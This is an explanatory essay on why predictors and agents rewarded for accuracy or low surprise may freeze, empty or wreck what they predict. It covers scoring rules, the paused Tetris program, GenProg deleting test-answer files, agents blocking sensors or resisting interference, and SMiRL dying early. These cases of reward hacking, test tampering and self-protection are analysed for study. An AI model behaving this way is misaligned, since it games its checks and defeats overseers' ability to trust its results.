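# Why a system rewarded for accurate prediction might destroy or simplify what it predicts

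## Two ways to improve a prediction score

A predictor is any system that uses information to make a forecast, such as a weather model, a bank's model of whether a borrower will default, or a language model that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. People who build predictors usually score them by comparing each forecast with what they later observe. This score is called a prediction objective. In machine learning, developers adjust the system over many rounds to improve the score.

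A prediction score can improve in two ways: the forecasts can get more accurate, or their target can get easier to forecast. A weather model can improve only in the first way, because it can't affect the weather. A system that can act, or whose forecasts people act on, may be able to improve in both ways, and the best score may then go to a system that freezes, empties or wrecks what its makers wanted to understand. The problem interests writers on AI safety partly because prediction seems like a harmless job to give a powerful machine. One proposal is the oracle, an AI system restricted to answering questions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the objection that scoring oracles on accuracy gives them an incentive to use their answers to make the world more predictable.

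### Losses and scoring rules

A loss is a penalty for a forecast, calculated once the outcome is known. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of predictors that affect their own data, uses "expected loss" or "risk" for the average loss over all the data the predictor might encounter. When forecasts are probabilities, statisticians call the penalty formula a scoring rule.

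Suppose a forecaster gives probability p that a coin will land heads. The Brier loss is (p − y)², where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A forecast of 70 per cent therefore has a loss of 0.09 if the coin lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails. The log loss is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the same forecast has a loss of 0.357 for heads and 1.204 for tails. The two rules differ most at the extremes, where a forecaster who was certain and wrong gets a Brier loss of 1 but an infinite log loss. Lower scores are better here, though some of the literature flips the sign.

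Both rules are strictly proper: a forecaster has the lowest expected loss only when it reports exactly what it believes. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y, a forecaster who thinks heads has a 70 per cent chance does best by announcing 100 per cent. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the idea came from meteorology, where Brier was looking in 1950 for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Public forecasting sites now use both rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. The log score is also, up to its sign, the cross-entropy loss with which developers train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper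 scoring rules*.

The guarantee of honesty depends on the assumption that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, a paper on the mathematical theory of prediction, states, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it."

### Entropy and divergence

Let the possible outcomes have true probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and let the forecast give them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Outcome i turns up with probability qᵢ and then costs −ln pᵢ, so the expected log loss is

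L = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ splits this into two pieces:

L = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the outcome, H(q), which measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is zero when one outcome is certain, is largest when all are equally likely, and does not depend on the forecast. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q‖p), which measures how far the forecast lies from the true probabilities. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 implies that −D = Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) = 0, where the last sum is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. D is zero only when every pᵢ equals qᵢ. A truthful forecast therefore minimizes the expected loss, which then equals the entropy.

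The Brier loss splits the same way. For a coin with true chance q of heads and a forecast of p, the expected Brier loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the variance of the outcome, which corresponds to entropy, and the second is the forecaster's error. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives the split for strictly proper scores in general.

In a fixed world, the entropy term is a constant that forecasters cannot change, but it still complicates comparisons between scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores from different sets of situations reflect both how predictable the situations were and how well the forecaster did. A mediocre forecaster of rain in a desert can therefore outscore an excellent one in a changeable climate.

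### Loading the coin

Once the system can influence the world, the entropy of what it predicts is no longer fixed. A perfect forecast of a fair coin, 50 per cent heads, has an expected log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If someone weights the coin so that it lands heads 99 per cent of the time, and the forecaster says 99 per cent, the expected losses fall to 0.056 and 0.0099.

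| True chance of heads | Forecast | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log loss | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.714 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.0099 |

The forecaster knows no more than before. It gave the right probability both times, so the divergence was zero both times, and only the coin changed. The middle rows show that changing the coin can improve the score far more than correcting a forecast. A forecaster who wrongly says 60 per cent for a fair coin gains 0.020 by correcting the mistake, whereas a perfect forecaster gains 0.637 when the coin is loaded, about thirty times as much. Even a careless forecaster who says 90 per cent for the loaded coin scores much better than a perfect forecaster of the fair one.

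If a is the system's action and q(a) is the resulting probability distribution over outcomes, then a forecast p has an expected log loss of H(q(a)) + D(q(a)‖p), where H is entropy and D is KL divergence. For any action, the best forecast is p = q(a), which reduces the loss to H(q(a)). The best action is then the one that makes the outcome most nearly certain. When predicting a coin flip, for example, the system can bring the loss to zero by using a two-headed coin and forecasting heads.

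Meteorologists usually correct for differences in predictability with a skill score, which compares a forecaster with a reference such as the historical average for the date. This helps with the coin only if the reference is updated after the coin is loaded. Against the old record of 50 per cent, loading the coin raises the forecaster's skill under the log rule from 0 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Against a reference of 99 per cent, the skill returns to 0, as it should. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, so the correction gives forecasters some room to gain by reporting something other than what they believe.

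The same ambiguity turns up in working systems. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to forecast, before each command, whether the check it ran would pass, and compared each forecast with the result. They justify their prediction loss by the identity above, which they state for a fixed distribution of outcomes. But the distribution shifts during training, because the agent writes the code under test and chooses which checks to run, and its actions are rewarded for correct forecasts as well as for solving the task. In the largest model, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44 to 69 per cent. Part of that rise could come from better code, which passes tests more dependably, rather than better foresight, and the hit rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. Tests on fixed programs show that some of the improvement is predictive skill. On two benchmarks of predicting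 what a program will do when it runs, the model scored 85.4 and 94.2 per cent, against 83.6 and 91.4 for a version trained without forecasts.

### Degenerate optima

If a coding agent's tests become predictable because its code works, the agent has done what people wanted. Loading a coin also makes the result predictable, but it defeats the purpose if the goal was to learn about the coin. A degenerate optimum is a solution that scores best on the stated objective but defeats the purpose for which people chose that objective. The formula doesn't specify that purpose, so it can't be used alone to identify a degenerate optimum. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that forecast which students are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them. The districts make the forecast in order to change the outcome, even though doing so makes the original forecast less accurate.

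The nearest standard term is specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A degenerate optimum is instead a property of an objective and the available options, so it can exist even if no system finds it.

For a predictor there are at least four routes to one, and they call for quite different abilities.

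The bluntest way to improve a prediction score is to stop the process being predicted. A system that can switch its target off, or hold it in one position, can predict it with almost no error. A well-known related case is a Tetris-playing program that paused the game for good. Stopping the process requires real power over the target. *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment* (Hübler and Pines, 1993) studied this kind of control in a small simulation. The environment was a single number following the logistic map, a one-line equation whose behaviour runs from steady to chaotic as one parameter rises. An agent fitted a model to the number's recent history and could also apply a driving force that pushed the number towards a pattern of the agent's choosing. Without control, prediction error in a chaotic environment grew exponentially with the number of steps ahead, but successful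 control kept it bounded. If only statistical error is counted, the best pattern to impose was a standstill or close to one.

An agent that held the number constant, however, collected data from only one part of its range, and its model, which filled the gaps by interpolation, developed large systematic errors. Imposing a chaotic pattern could work better, because the agent then collected data across the whole range. A predictor with a crude model may therefore have a reason to keep its target changing. This reason looks fragile, because Hübler and Pines note that other ways of interpolating could weaken the effect.

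A system that cannot change the process it predicts may still be able to improve its score by moving to where little happens. This requires control only over where the system is, where its sensors point or which questions it takes on. *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013) considers a robot whose controller picks each movement to minimise the error of the robot's own predictor. According to the paper, the error should fall very quickly, but the predictor may end up specialising in a small part of what the robot could experience, such as what happens when the robot does not move. A predictor that does this harms nothing in the world, but it learns almost nothing.

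Even an oracle that can only output text can change the outcome if people trust its forecasts enough to act on them, as drivers do when they all take the road a navigation system names as fastest. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, the one that leaves the least uncertainty gets the best score. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a pull towards such low-entropy forecasts undesirable even in a predictor that is otherwise roughly accurate. The choice of p now also affects both the entropy and the divergence, so the two terms are no longer separate, and the forecast with the best expected score need not be accurate.

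A system can also improve its score by altering the measurement of an outcome without changing the outcome itself. Every prediction score compares a forecast with an observation, which is produced by something like a sensor, a log file or grading code. Taping over a camera's lens makes its pictures perfectly predictable. A coding agent that has to forecast whether a test will pass could rewrite the test so that it passes whatever the code does. This requires the ability to change some part of the measurement process, which may be much easier to get than control over the event. The score can't be used to detect the tampering, because a covered lens and an empty, unlit room produce the same black image.

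### Errors, overfitting and what training looks for

A degenerate optimum is easy to confuse with more familiar failures. Better data or more training should reduce an ordinary forecasting error, which shows up as divergence. At a degenerate optimum, the forecasts are correct and the divergence is already near zero, so there is no such error left to fix.

Waghmare and Ziegel distinguish the average score on a sample, which a training procedure can compute, from the expected score under the true distribution, which is what matters. Overfitting is a gap between the two. Someone who sees a fair coin land heads four times in five flips and predicts 80 per cent heads has a log loss of 0.500 on those flips, better than a perfect forecaster could expect, but an expected loss of 0.916 on the next one. Fresh data expose this mistake, but if the system has loaded the coin, fresh flips only confirm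 its loss of 0.056. Testing the system on an untouched coin doesn't help much either, because a competent forecaster will say 50 per cent and look normal, so someone has to check what happened to the original coin.

A trained system will not necessarily seek such a solution. Whether the solution is optimal depends on the objective and the options open to the system, but training is a particular search that may never compare those options. A language model trained on text people have already written faces a fixed q, so none of its outputs during that training can lower the entropy of the text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers whether a capable system trained to minimise prediction error might learn to influence the world it models. It argues that the pressure to steer comes from letting the consequences of deployed predictions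 affect training. This includes the less obvious case of choosing between versions of a model by the errors each one makes after release. The proposed predictor trains on a fixed dataset, under rules that forbid any such feedback.

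## Pausing the game and other ways of stopping the process

The program that paused Tetris permanently compared thousands of options for each second of play. Murphy (2013) described it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, a paper written for a joke conference, with a note that the work was entirely real. The program was meant to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console, without being given knowledge of any particular game.

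### How the Tetris program came to pause

The console has 2,048 bytes of general working memory, and its games store facts such as the score, the level and the number of lives at fixed places there. Murphy assumed that winning always means some of these values go up. He recorded himself playing a game briefly, and a learning program searched the recording for values that rose. A single byte can fall even as the player advances. In Super Mario Bros., for example, the level number drops from 4 to 1 when the player moves from world 1 to world 2. The program therefore looked for ordered lists of bytes, which it compared by their first byte, using later bytes only to break ties. With the world first and the level second, (2, 1) ranks above (1, 4). The program built many such lists from different slices of the recording and gave more weight to those that rose most between the recording's beginning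 and end. The program had no information about what the bytes meant. Some held the score or the player's position, but others held timers or the current position in the music, which advance whatever the player does.

A separate playing program then chose the button presses. It ran the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save a game's state and return to it later. It cut the human's button presses into snippets of ten frames, a sixth of a second, and strung them together at random into 40 candidate futures of 50 to 800 frames each. At each decision it tried the first ten frames of every future, played all 40 futures after each one, and kept the ten frames that led to the largest gains in the weighted lists. It then replaced the worst futures and began again. Sixteen seconds of play took about an hour on a high-end desktop computer.

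In Tetris, the program stacked pieces quickly and badly and never cleared a line. Murphy thinks it did this because placing a piece earns a few points, which looked like progress. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

The program could press start because Murphy had pressed it in the recording to get through the menus. Once the stack was near the top, the unpaused futures that the program tried presumably all ended in defeat. The rule for choosing an opening counted only the futures that raised the score, so these added little or nothing. A paused future kept everything gained so far and probably added a little more. Murphy suggests a similar effect in another game, Bubble Bobble, where the music kept advancing during a pause and so looked like modest progress. The program therefore chose the small gain from pausing, both then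 and at every later decision.

Pausing also helped the program in Bubble Bobble. When in danger, it paused for about a thousand frames, discarding candidate futures until it found a good one, then unpaused and killed three monsters. The program did not avoid defeat in every game; after finishing the second level of Super Mario Bros., it jumped straight into the first pit of the third. Murphy attributes this to the fact that dying set it back only one screen and to a score that ignored lives. The program paused in Tetris because losing would have worsened its score in that game and the search had found nothing better.

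The program's score measured apparent progress, not predictive accuracy. The emulator always gives the same result for the same button presses, so the program could run a move to see what it would do and then go back, without having to forecast anything. The case shows that a search for actions that raise a score can end by stopping the process when stopping protects that score. Working out when stopping would also protect a prediction score takes a separate calculation.

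### Predicting a game with a pause button

Suppose an agent must forecast each frame of a video game before it appears, and also holds the controller, which has a pause button. Its error averages 0.3 per frame during play, so playing through a 1,000-frame session gives a total error of 300. If it plays one frame and then pauses, the other 999 frames show a still picture, which it can forecast without error, so its total error is 0.3.

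Murphy's program had to look well ahead to benefit from pausing, but this agent does not, because pausing makes the next frame easier to predict.

Whether stopping the game gives the agent the best score depends on how the score combines the results for each frame, and on whether frames keep arriving after the game stops. A pause leaves a still picture on the screen, and the scoring continues. Cutting the power might end the session, so the score would cover only the frames already seen. For simplicity, we treat each forecast as either right or wrong, so an error of 0.3 means the agent is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

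| Score | Play all 1,000 frames | Stop after one frame, still frames keep coming | Stop after one frame, no more frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed loss (lower is better) | 300 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average loss per scored frame (lower is better) | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| One point per correct forecast (higher is better) | 700 | 999.7 | 0.7 |

If the loss is summed over frames and is never negative, another frame can only raise the total or leave it unchanged. Stopping early therefore keeps the total low whether the agent pauses the game or cuts the power, and it has no reason to prefer either. Log loss is never negative for discrete outcomes such as heads and tails, but it can fall below zero for continuous quantities, because a probability density can exceed one. An agent that forecasts a frozen value within an ever narrower range can then lower its total with every frame, so it does better if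 the frames keep coming.

An agent scored on its average loss can still gain by stopping early, even when stopping also ends the scoring. Its expected average is 0.3 whether it plans to play one frame or 1,000, but it can lower that by waiting to see how it is doing before it decides. Suppose it stops if its first forecast is right and otherwise plays to the end. It then has a 70 per cent chance of finishing with an average of zero and a 30 per cent chance of finishing with about 0.3, so its expected average falls to about 0.09, although it forecasts no better than before.

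If an agent earns a point for each correct forecast, pausing is its best move when still frames keep coming and its worst when no more frames arrive. This score is one minus the loss on each frame. Over a fixed 1,000 frames, using it instead of the negative loss adds 1,000 to every total and leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged. When the agent controls the number of frames, the same switch adds a bonus for each frame it keeps going. Suppose each frame earns a constant c minus the error, and the error averages 0.3 during play. Then k frames of play earn k(c − 0.3) on average. If no frames follow a stop, the agent should play on when c is above 0.3 and stop at once when it is below.

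Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected future reward values death exactly like being stuck forever in a state with zero reward. They define death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, provided something better is available, but if rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to reverse its behaviour, although in the standard theory, where the environment never ends, adding a constant to every reward does not affect behaviour.

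Engineers have run into the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. One method trains a second network to estimate the probability D that a piece of behaviour came from the expert, and uses that estimate to reward the agent. The reward log D is never positive, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents given this reward tend to end an episode as soon as possible. Positive rewards instead encourage an agent to keep going rather than finish its task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces the bias to the zero reward that these methods implicitly give to everything after an episode ends, and proposes learning a reward for that state too. In the prediction game, the equivalent would be a penalty for each frame that never arrives. A penalty above 0.3 removes the gain from cutting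 the power, but it doesn't discourage pausing, because the still frames do arrive.

If an agent earns points for correct predictions and the clock keeps running, it also has a reason to protect itself from interference. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an ideal agent that gets one point each time it correctly predicts its next input and can insert a program of its choice between the world and its own sensors. They argue that it would feed itself a predictable sequence and block the real observations. They then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. The agent now has to stay intact to keep collecting points, but to watch for threats it has to look at a world it can't predict perfectly. In the game above, an agent that has paused after one frame would miss about 500 points if someone unplugged the console halfway through the session. If it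 were scored by summed loss instead, unplugging the console wouldn't worsen its score.

### Empty lists and deleted answers

Researchers have seen programs stop working or empty the thing being measured, though these programs were not scored on prediction. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Several concern GenProg, which repairs faulty software by randomly changing the code, running tests, and breeding from the versions that pass the most. Some of the GenProg stories originally come from *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of the system's creators.

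MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, in which nothing can be out of order. Weimer's slides describe the same tests and result, and report that more tests produced a better repair.

Another set of tests compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files on the same machine. According to Lehman and colleagues, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One of them had deleted the files, and because the test had nothing left to compare against, it gave full marks to that program and all the others. This example is the closest to the prediction game, because the score measured the distance between an output and a record, and a missing record counted as zero distance.

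Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for this story, but the paper does not contain it. The paper mentions only that mutated programs could run arbitrary code, which is why the researchers tested them inside a virtual machine. One line in Weimer's slides does report that the program deleted the trusted output and produced nothing itself. The detail about the rivals comes from the 2018 collection, whose co-authors include all three researchers. The evidence is therefore testimony from the people involved rather than a written-up experiment.

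GenProg did something closer to pausing when researchers capped programs' processor time to catch infinite loops. According to both accounts, it produced programs that slept forever and so used almost no processor time. Weimer advised people who write tests to ask whether an empty program, or one that never finishes, could pass them.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) measured how common such solutions were among GenProg's published repairs by examining each one. Of the 110 that actually gave the right output on every test, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of 105 defects, against a reported 55. The researchers then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It passed all the tests for 27 defects, against GenProg's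 18, and correctly repaired 3.

Deletion was sometimes a reasonable repair. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's creators, describes a repair that closed a security hole in a web server's software by disabling one kind of text replacement. When they replayed past traffic, the share of responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that such a repair may be acceptable when the hole is severe and no human is available to fix it properly.

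### Disabling the pause button

Removing the start button would prevent the pausing seen in the Tetris case. Murphy found the button a nuisance but was reluctant to ban it, partly because the program had used it so well in Bubble Bobble. In the prediction game, the designers would lose nothing by banning it, but the system would still have other, less effective ways to get a picture that is easy to predict. The table below gives made-up but plausible figures for these, assuming that the loss is summed and that frames keep coming.

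| Move | Frames of ordinary play first | Error per frame afterwards | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Crash the game so that the picture freezes | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Go back to a title screen with a blinking logo | 10 | 0.01 | 12.9 |
| Lose on purpose and stay on the "game over" screen | 150 | 0 | 45 |
| Stand still in a safe corner | 30 | 0.05 | 57.5 |
| Play to the end | 1,000 | none left | 300 |

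If the designers ban pausing, the lowest loss the agent can reach rises from 0.3 to 6, which still leaves it with 98 per cent of the original gain. If they also block crashes, the title screen and deliberate defeat, the agent can still get 81 per cent of that gain by standing in the corner. Standing in the corner is a small version of the dark room, a state with almost nothing to observe.

Most of these tactics have precedents. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class tournament of five-in-a-row at the University of Texas, in which an evolved player won many games by requesting a move enormously far away. Its opponents' programs crashed because they ran out of memory trying to extend the board that far. Murphy's program flipped between the Tetris menu and the title screen for several seconds before it started to play. During development, the snippet "press no buttons" sometimes filled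 all 40 of the program's candidate futures, until Murphy capped the weight of any one snippet.

Which of these moves ranks next also depends on how forecasts are scored. Suppose the agent gets one point per correct forecast, and no more frames arrive after the game crashes or is lost. Crashing then earns 14 points and losing earns 105, compared with 700 for playing to the end. Staying on the title screen earns about 987 and staying in the safe corner about 943, so the agent should keep the game running and do as little as possible.

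Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, is a real case of a search finding a second workaround after the first was blocked. He wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that outpaced its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When he randomised the inputs, the organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

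Blocking bad solutions does not guarantee that the search will find a good one. Lehman and colleagues say that in the GenProg anecdotes, better scoring or a ban on certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. But when Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the faulty repairs, and reran GenProg on the defects it had repaired incorrectly, it produced no repairs. They suggest that either the search was too inefficient or GenProg could not construct the right repairs. To support the second explanation, they note that a later system could construct correct repairs for 20 of the 105 defects, and that GenProg could construct only 3 of those repairs.

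## Agents rewarded for low surprise, for curiosity or for compression

Neuroscience has a parallel to an agent that stands in a safe corner because the picture hardly changes there. According to Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things act to minimise surprise. Critics replied that few places are less surprising than a dark, silent room, yet animals don't shut themselves in one and stay there. Researchers have since built agents that minimise surprise and others that seek it out, so there is now experimental evidence of the behaviour each reward produces.

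### The dark room objection

In this theory, the surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o|m), where m is the organism's model, meaning everything it expects, whether inborn or learned. This is the log loss again. An organism can't calculate it directly, because it would have to add up every possible hidden cause of what it senses. The theory therefore has it minimise a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, the free energy:

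F = −ln p(o|m) + D(q(s)‖p(s|o,m))

Here s is the hidden cause, q(s) is the organism's current guess about it, and D is the divergence between that guess and the best one available. The organism can lower F through perception, which improves the guess, or through action, which changes what it observes. For example, it can move to a dark place and stay there.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, replied that creatures like us do not expect to live in dark rooms, so we would find it surprising to be in one. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes this argument formal by distinguishing the entropy of an organism's states from their long-term surprise given a particular model. An animal with an inborn aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar would find a long stay in the dark surprising, even if the darkness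 never changed.

For example, suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.1 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over 100 daylight scenes. Each moment in the dark then has a surprise of −ln 0.001, or 6.9, while each moment among the daylight scenes has a surprise of 4.6. The dark room has zero entropy, but it is more surprising because the model gives darkness a lower probability than any of the daylight scenes.

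The result depends on that 0.1 per cent. If the model gives darkness a probability of 2 per cent instead, surprise is 3.9 per moment in the dark and still 4.6 in daylight, so the animal should stay in. And if the model learns from experience, a long stay will raise the probability of darkness towards one and lower the surprise towards zero. The reply therefore works only if the animal's expectation against darkness is strong and hard to unlearn.

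*The Dark Room Problem* (2020), by the psychologists Sun and Firestone, argues that such expectations explain too much. Sun and Firestone also reject the idea that hunger would drive anyone out of the room. Someone lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier and then die, so hunger need not raise prediction error. They doubt that curiosity is enough either. Leaving the room might reduce error in the long run, but people also dance, ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and it isn't clear that all of this makes them better predictors.

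Sun and Firestone then compared Friston's reply to an argument by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that people do what reinforcement has trained them to do. Asked why people talk to themselves when nobody rewards them for it, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain any behaviour. Sun and Firestone think "I predict I won't linger in dark rooms" has the same weakness. Either people don't have such predictions, or a theorist can supply one for whatever people do.

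It is also hard to explain how a prediction produces an action. A thirsty animal that predicts it will drink can remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it may be easier. If the animal could not drop the prediction, it would have to drink. But people on a hunger strike or a religious fast resist hunger or thirst, apparently by revising what they predict they will do.

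Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answered that predictions differ in precision, the weight they carry against contrary evidence. Some predictions about the body's needs have high precision from birth, and others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. The ranking can change, so a person can still go on hunger strike. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe the idea as a bias towards predicting good outcomes, such as full bellies and adequate hydration, which the organism then acts to bring about.

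A different answer came from Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, who look at surprise over a long period. An organism that wants few surprises later should find out about its surroundings now, even if that means more surprises at first. The quantity it minimises is the expected free energy of a course of action, which has several versions. A common one is

G = −E[ln p(o)] − E[D(q(s|o)‖q(s))]

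The averages are over the observations the organism expects if it takes that course. The first term is the expected surprise, measured against built-in preferences p(o). The second is the expected information gain, which is how far the observations would shift the organism's beliefs about hidden causes. This term is subtracted, so a larger expected gain lowers G.

Information gain gives an agent a reason to light a dark room only while it has something left to learn. An animal in the dark might consider four arrangements of the furniture equally likely. Switching on the light would reveal the right one, an information gain of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, so the animal should do it unless the lit room is more surprising than the dark one by more than that. Once the animal knows the arrangement, the light provides no more information, and whether it stays on depends only on the animal's preferences.

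Seth and colleagues say their version makes testable predictions, for example about eye movements. They acknowledge that it may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They describe the free energy principle as a framework rather than a testable hypothesis.

The reply does seem to remove the paradox for animals. Natural selection could have given them strong expectations about food, water and company, and the mathematics doesn't require a steady environment to match those expectations. But then the expectations are what explain the animals' behaviour. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat, unlike a human, might expect to spend long periods in the dark. According to *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the book of that name, models differ between species and individuals, so researchers have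 to work out case by case what an organism minimises.

The reply leaves the designer of an artificial agent with the problem of choosing its expectations, because no evolutionary history supplies them. These expectations then do the job that a reward function does in other agents. If the designer leaves out an aversion to dark rooms, the agent may prefer them.

### SMiRL: an agent with no built-in expectations

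*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for surprise minimising reinforcement learning, describes an agent that has to form its expectations from what it sees. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. This agent's reward is how familiar its current situation looks.

Each episode, such as one game, begins with an empty history. The agent acts and the environment moves to a new state. A density model, which assigns a probability to every possible state, has been fitted to the states seen so far in the episode, and the agent receives

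r = ln p(new state)

The program then adds the new state to the history and refits the density model. After a batch of episodes, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The policy receives the current state, the density model's parameters and the time step, so it can account for how current actions will change which states are familiar later. An agent might spend some time in an unfamiliar state to reach a steady one. Maximising this reward reduces the sum of the entropy of the states the agent visits and a term that grows as the density model fits those states less well.

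Most of the density models are simple. In Tetris, the model records the share of past boards in which each square was filled, and treats the squares as independent. Suppose each of the 40 squares on a small board has been empty 95 per cent of the time. The reward is then 40 × ln 0.95, or −2.1, for an empty board and −60.9 for a half-full one. For the robot tasks, the model fits a bell curve to each joint angle and speed, so the reward is higher when the readings stay close to their average and when they have varied little.

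Berseth and colleagues rewarded an agent for low surprise in a small version of Tetris, with a board 4 squares wide and 10 high and pieces of three squares. Nobody told the agent the rules or the score, but after 3,000 rounds of training it played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Clearing rows kept surprise low because the board went on looking as it had before, whereas a full board was unusual. Two other agents, rewarded for novelty, built more and more varied heaps of blocks, and their scores got worse over time.

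In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that started sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and another stayed on a pedestal while the program pushed it and threw boxes at it. The novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off. In a maze with pursuing enemies and doors whose positions changed each time, the best policy was to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early on but a quiet room later. SMiRL learned that policy only when it was given an added bonus for visiting new places.

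In a further experiment relevant to the dark room debate, the researchers loaded the history with pictures of a chosen Tetris pattern before the game began, and the agent tried to build that pattern. Loading the history with eight recordings of walking helped a humanoid learn to walk with fewer falls. Expectations supplied in advance worked as goals, much as defenders of the free energy principle say, but a person had to choose them.

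### Why calm surroundings produce trivial behaviour

Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do well only in unstable environments, where disruptions happen even if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, pieces keep falling and random button presses soon leave a messy board, so keeping the board familiar takes skill. In a calm environment, random or idle behaviour already leaves things much as they were, so the agent has little surprise to remove and no reason to learn.

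They measured this by comparing the entropy of the states visited by SMiRL, by a novelty seeker called random network distillation (RND), and by an agent acting at random. Each figure below is the difference from the random agent's entropy, and a more negative sum indicates a less stable environment.

| Game | Novelty seeker | SMiRL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
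| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, the novelty seeker found barely more variety than random play, because the game already supplies so much, while SMiRL reduced variety sharply. In Berzerk, SMiRL's figure was within the margin of error of random play. The sum is a rough guide, since SMiRL reduced entropy by more in Gravitar than in Tetris, and the scales depend on how each game represents its states. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee the desired play. In Assault, SMiRL hid on the left of the screen, though it was good at shooting ships from there.

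In some unstable games, SMiRL found ways to reduce surprise by losing. In Doom, it learned to die as quickly as possible, because a new game put it back in a familiar starting position. The researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, it piled the pieces into one tower to lose early. The researchers then let the episode continue after a loss, with a fresh board but the old history, so that the agent had to learn to clear rows. Because the Tetris reward can never be positive, actually ending the episode would also give the agent a better total, as with the summed loss in the paused game.

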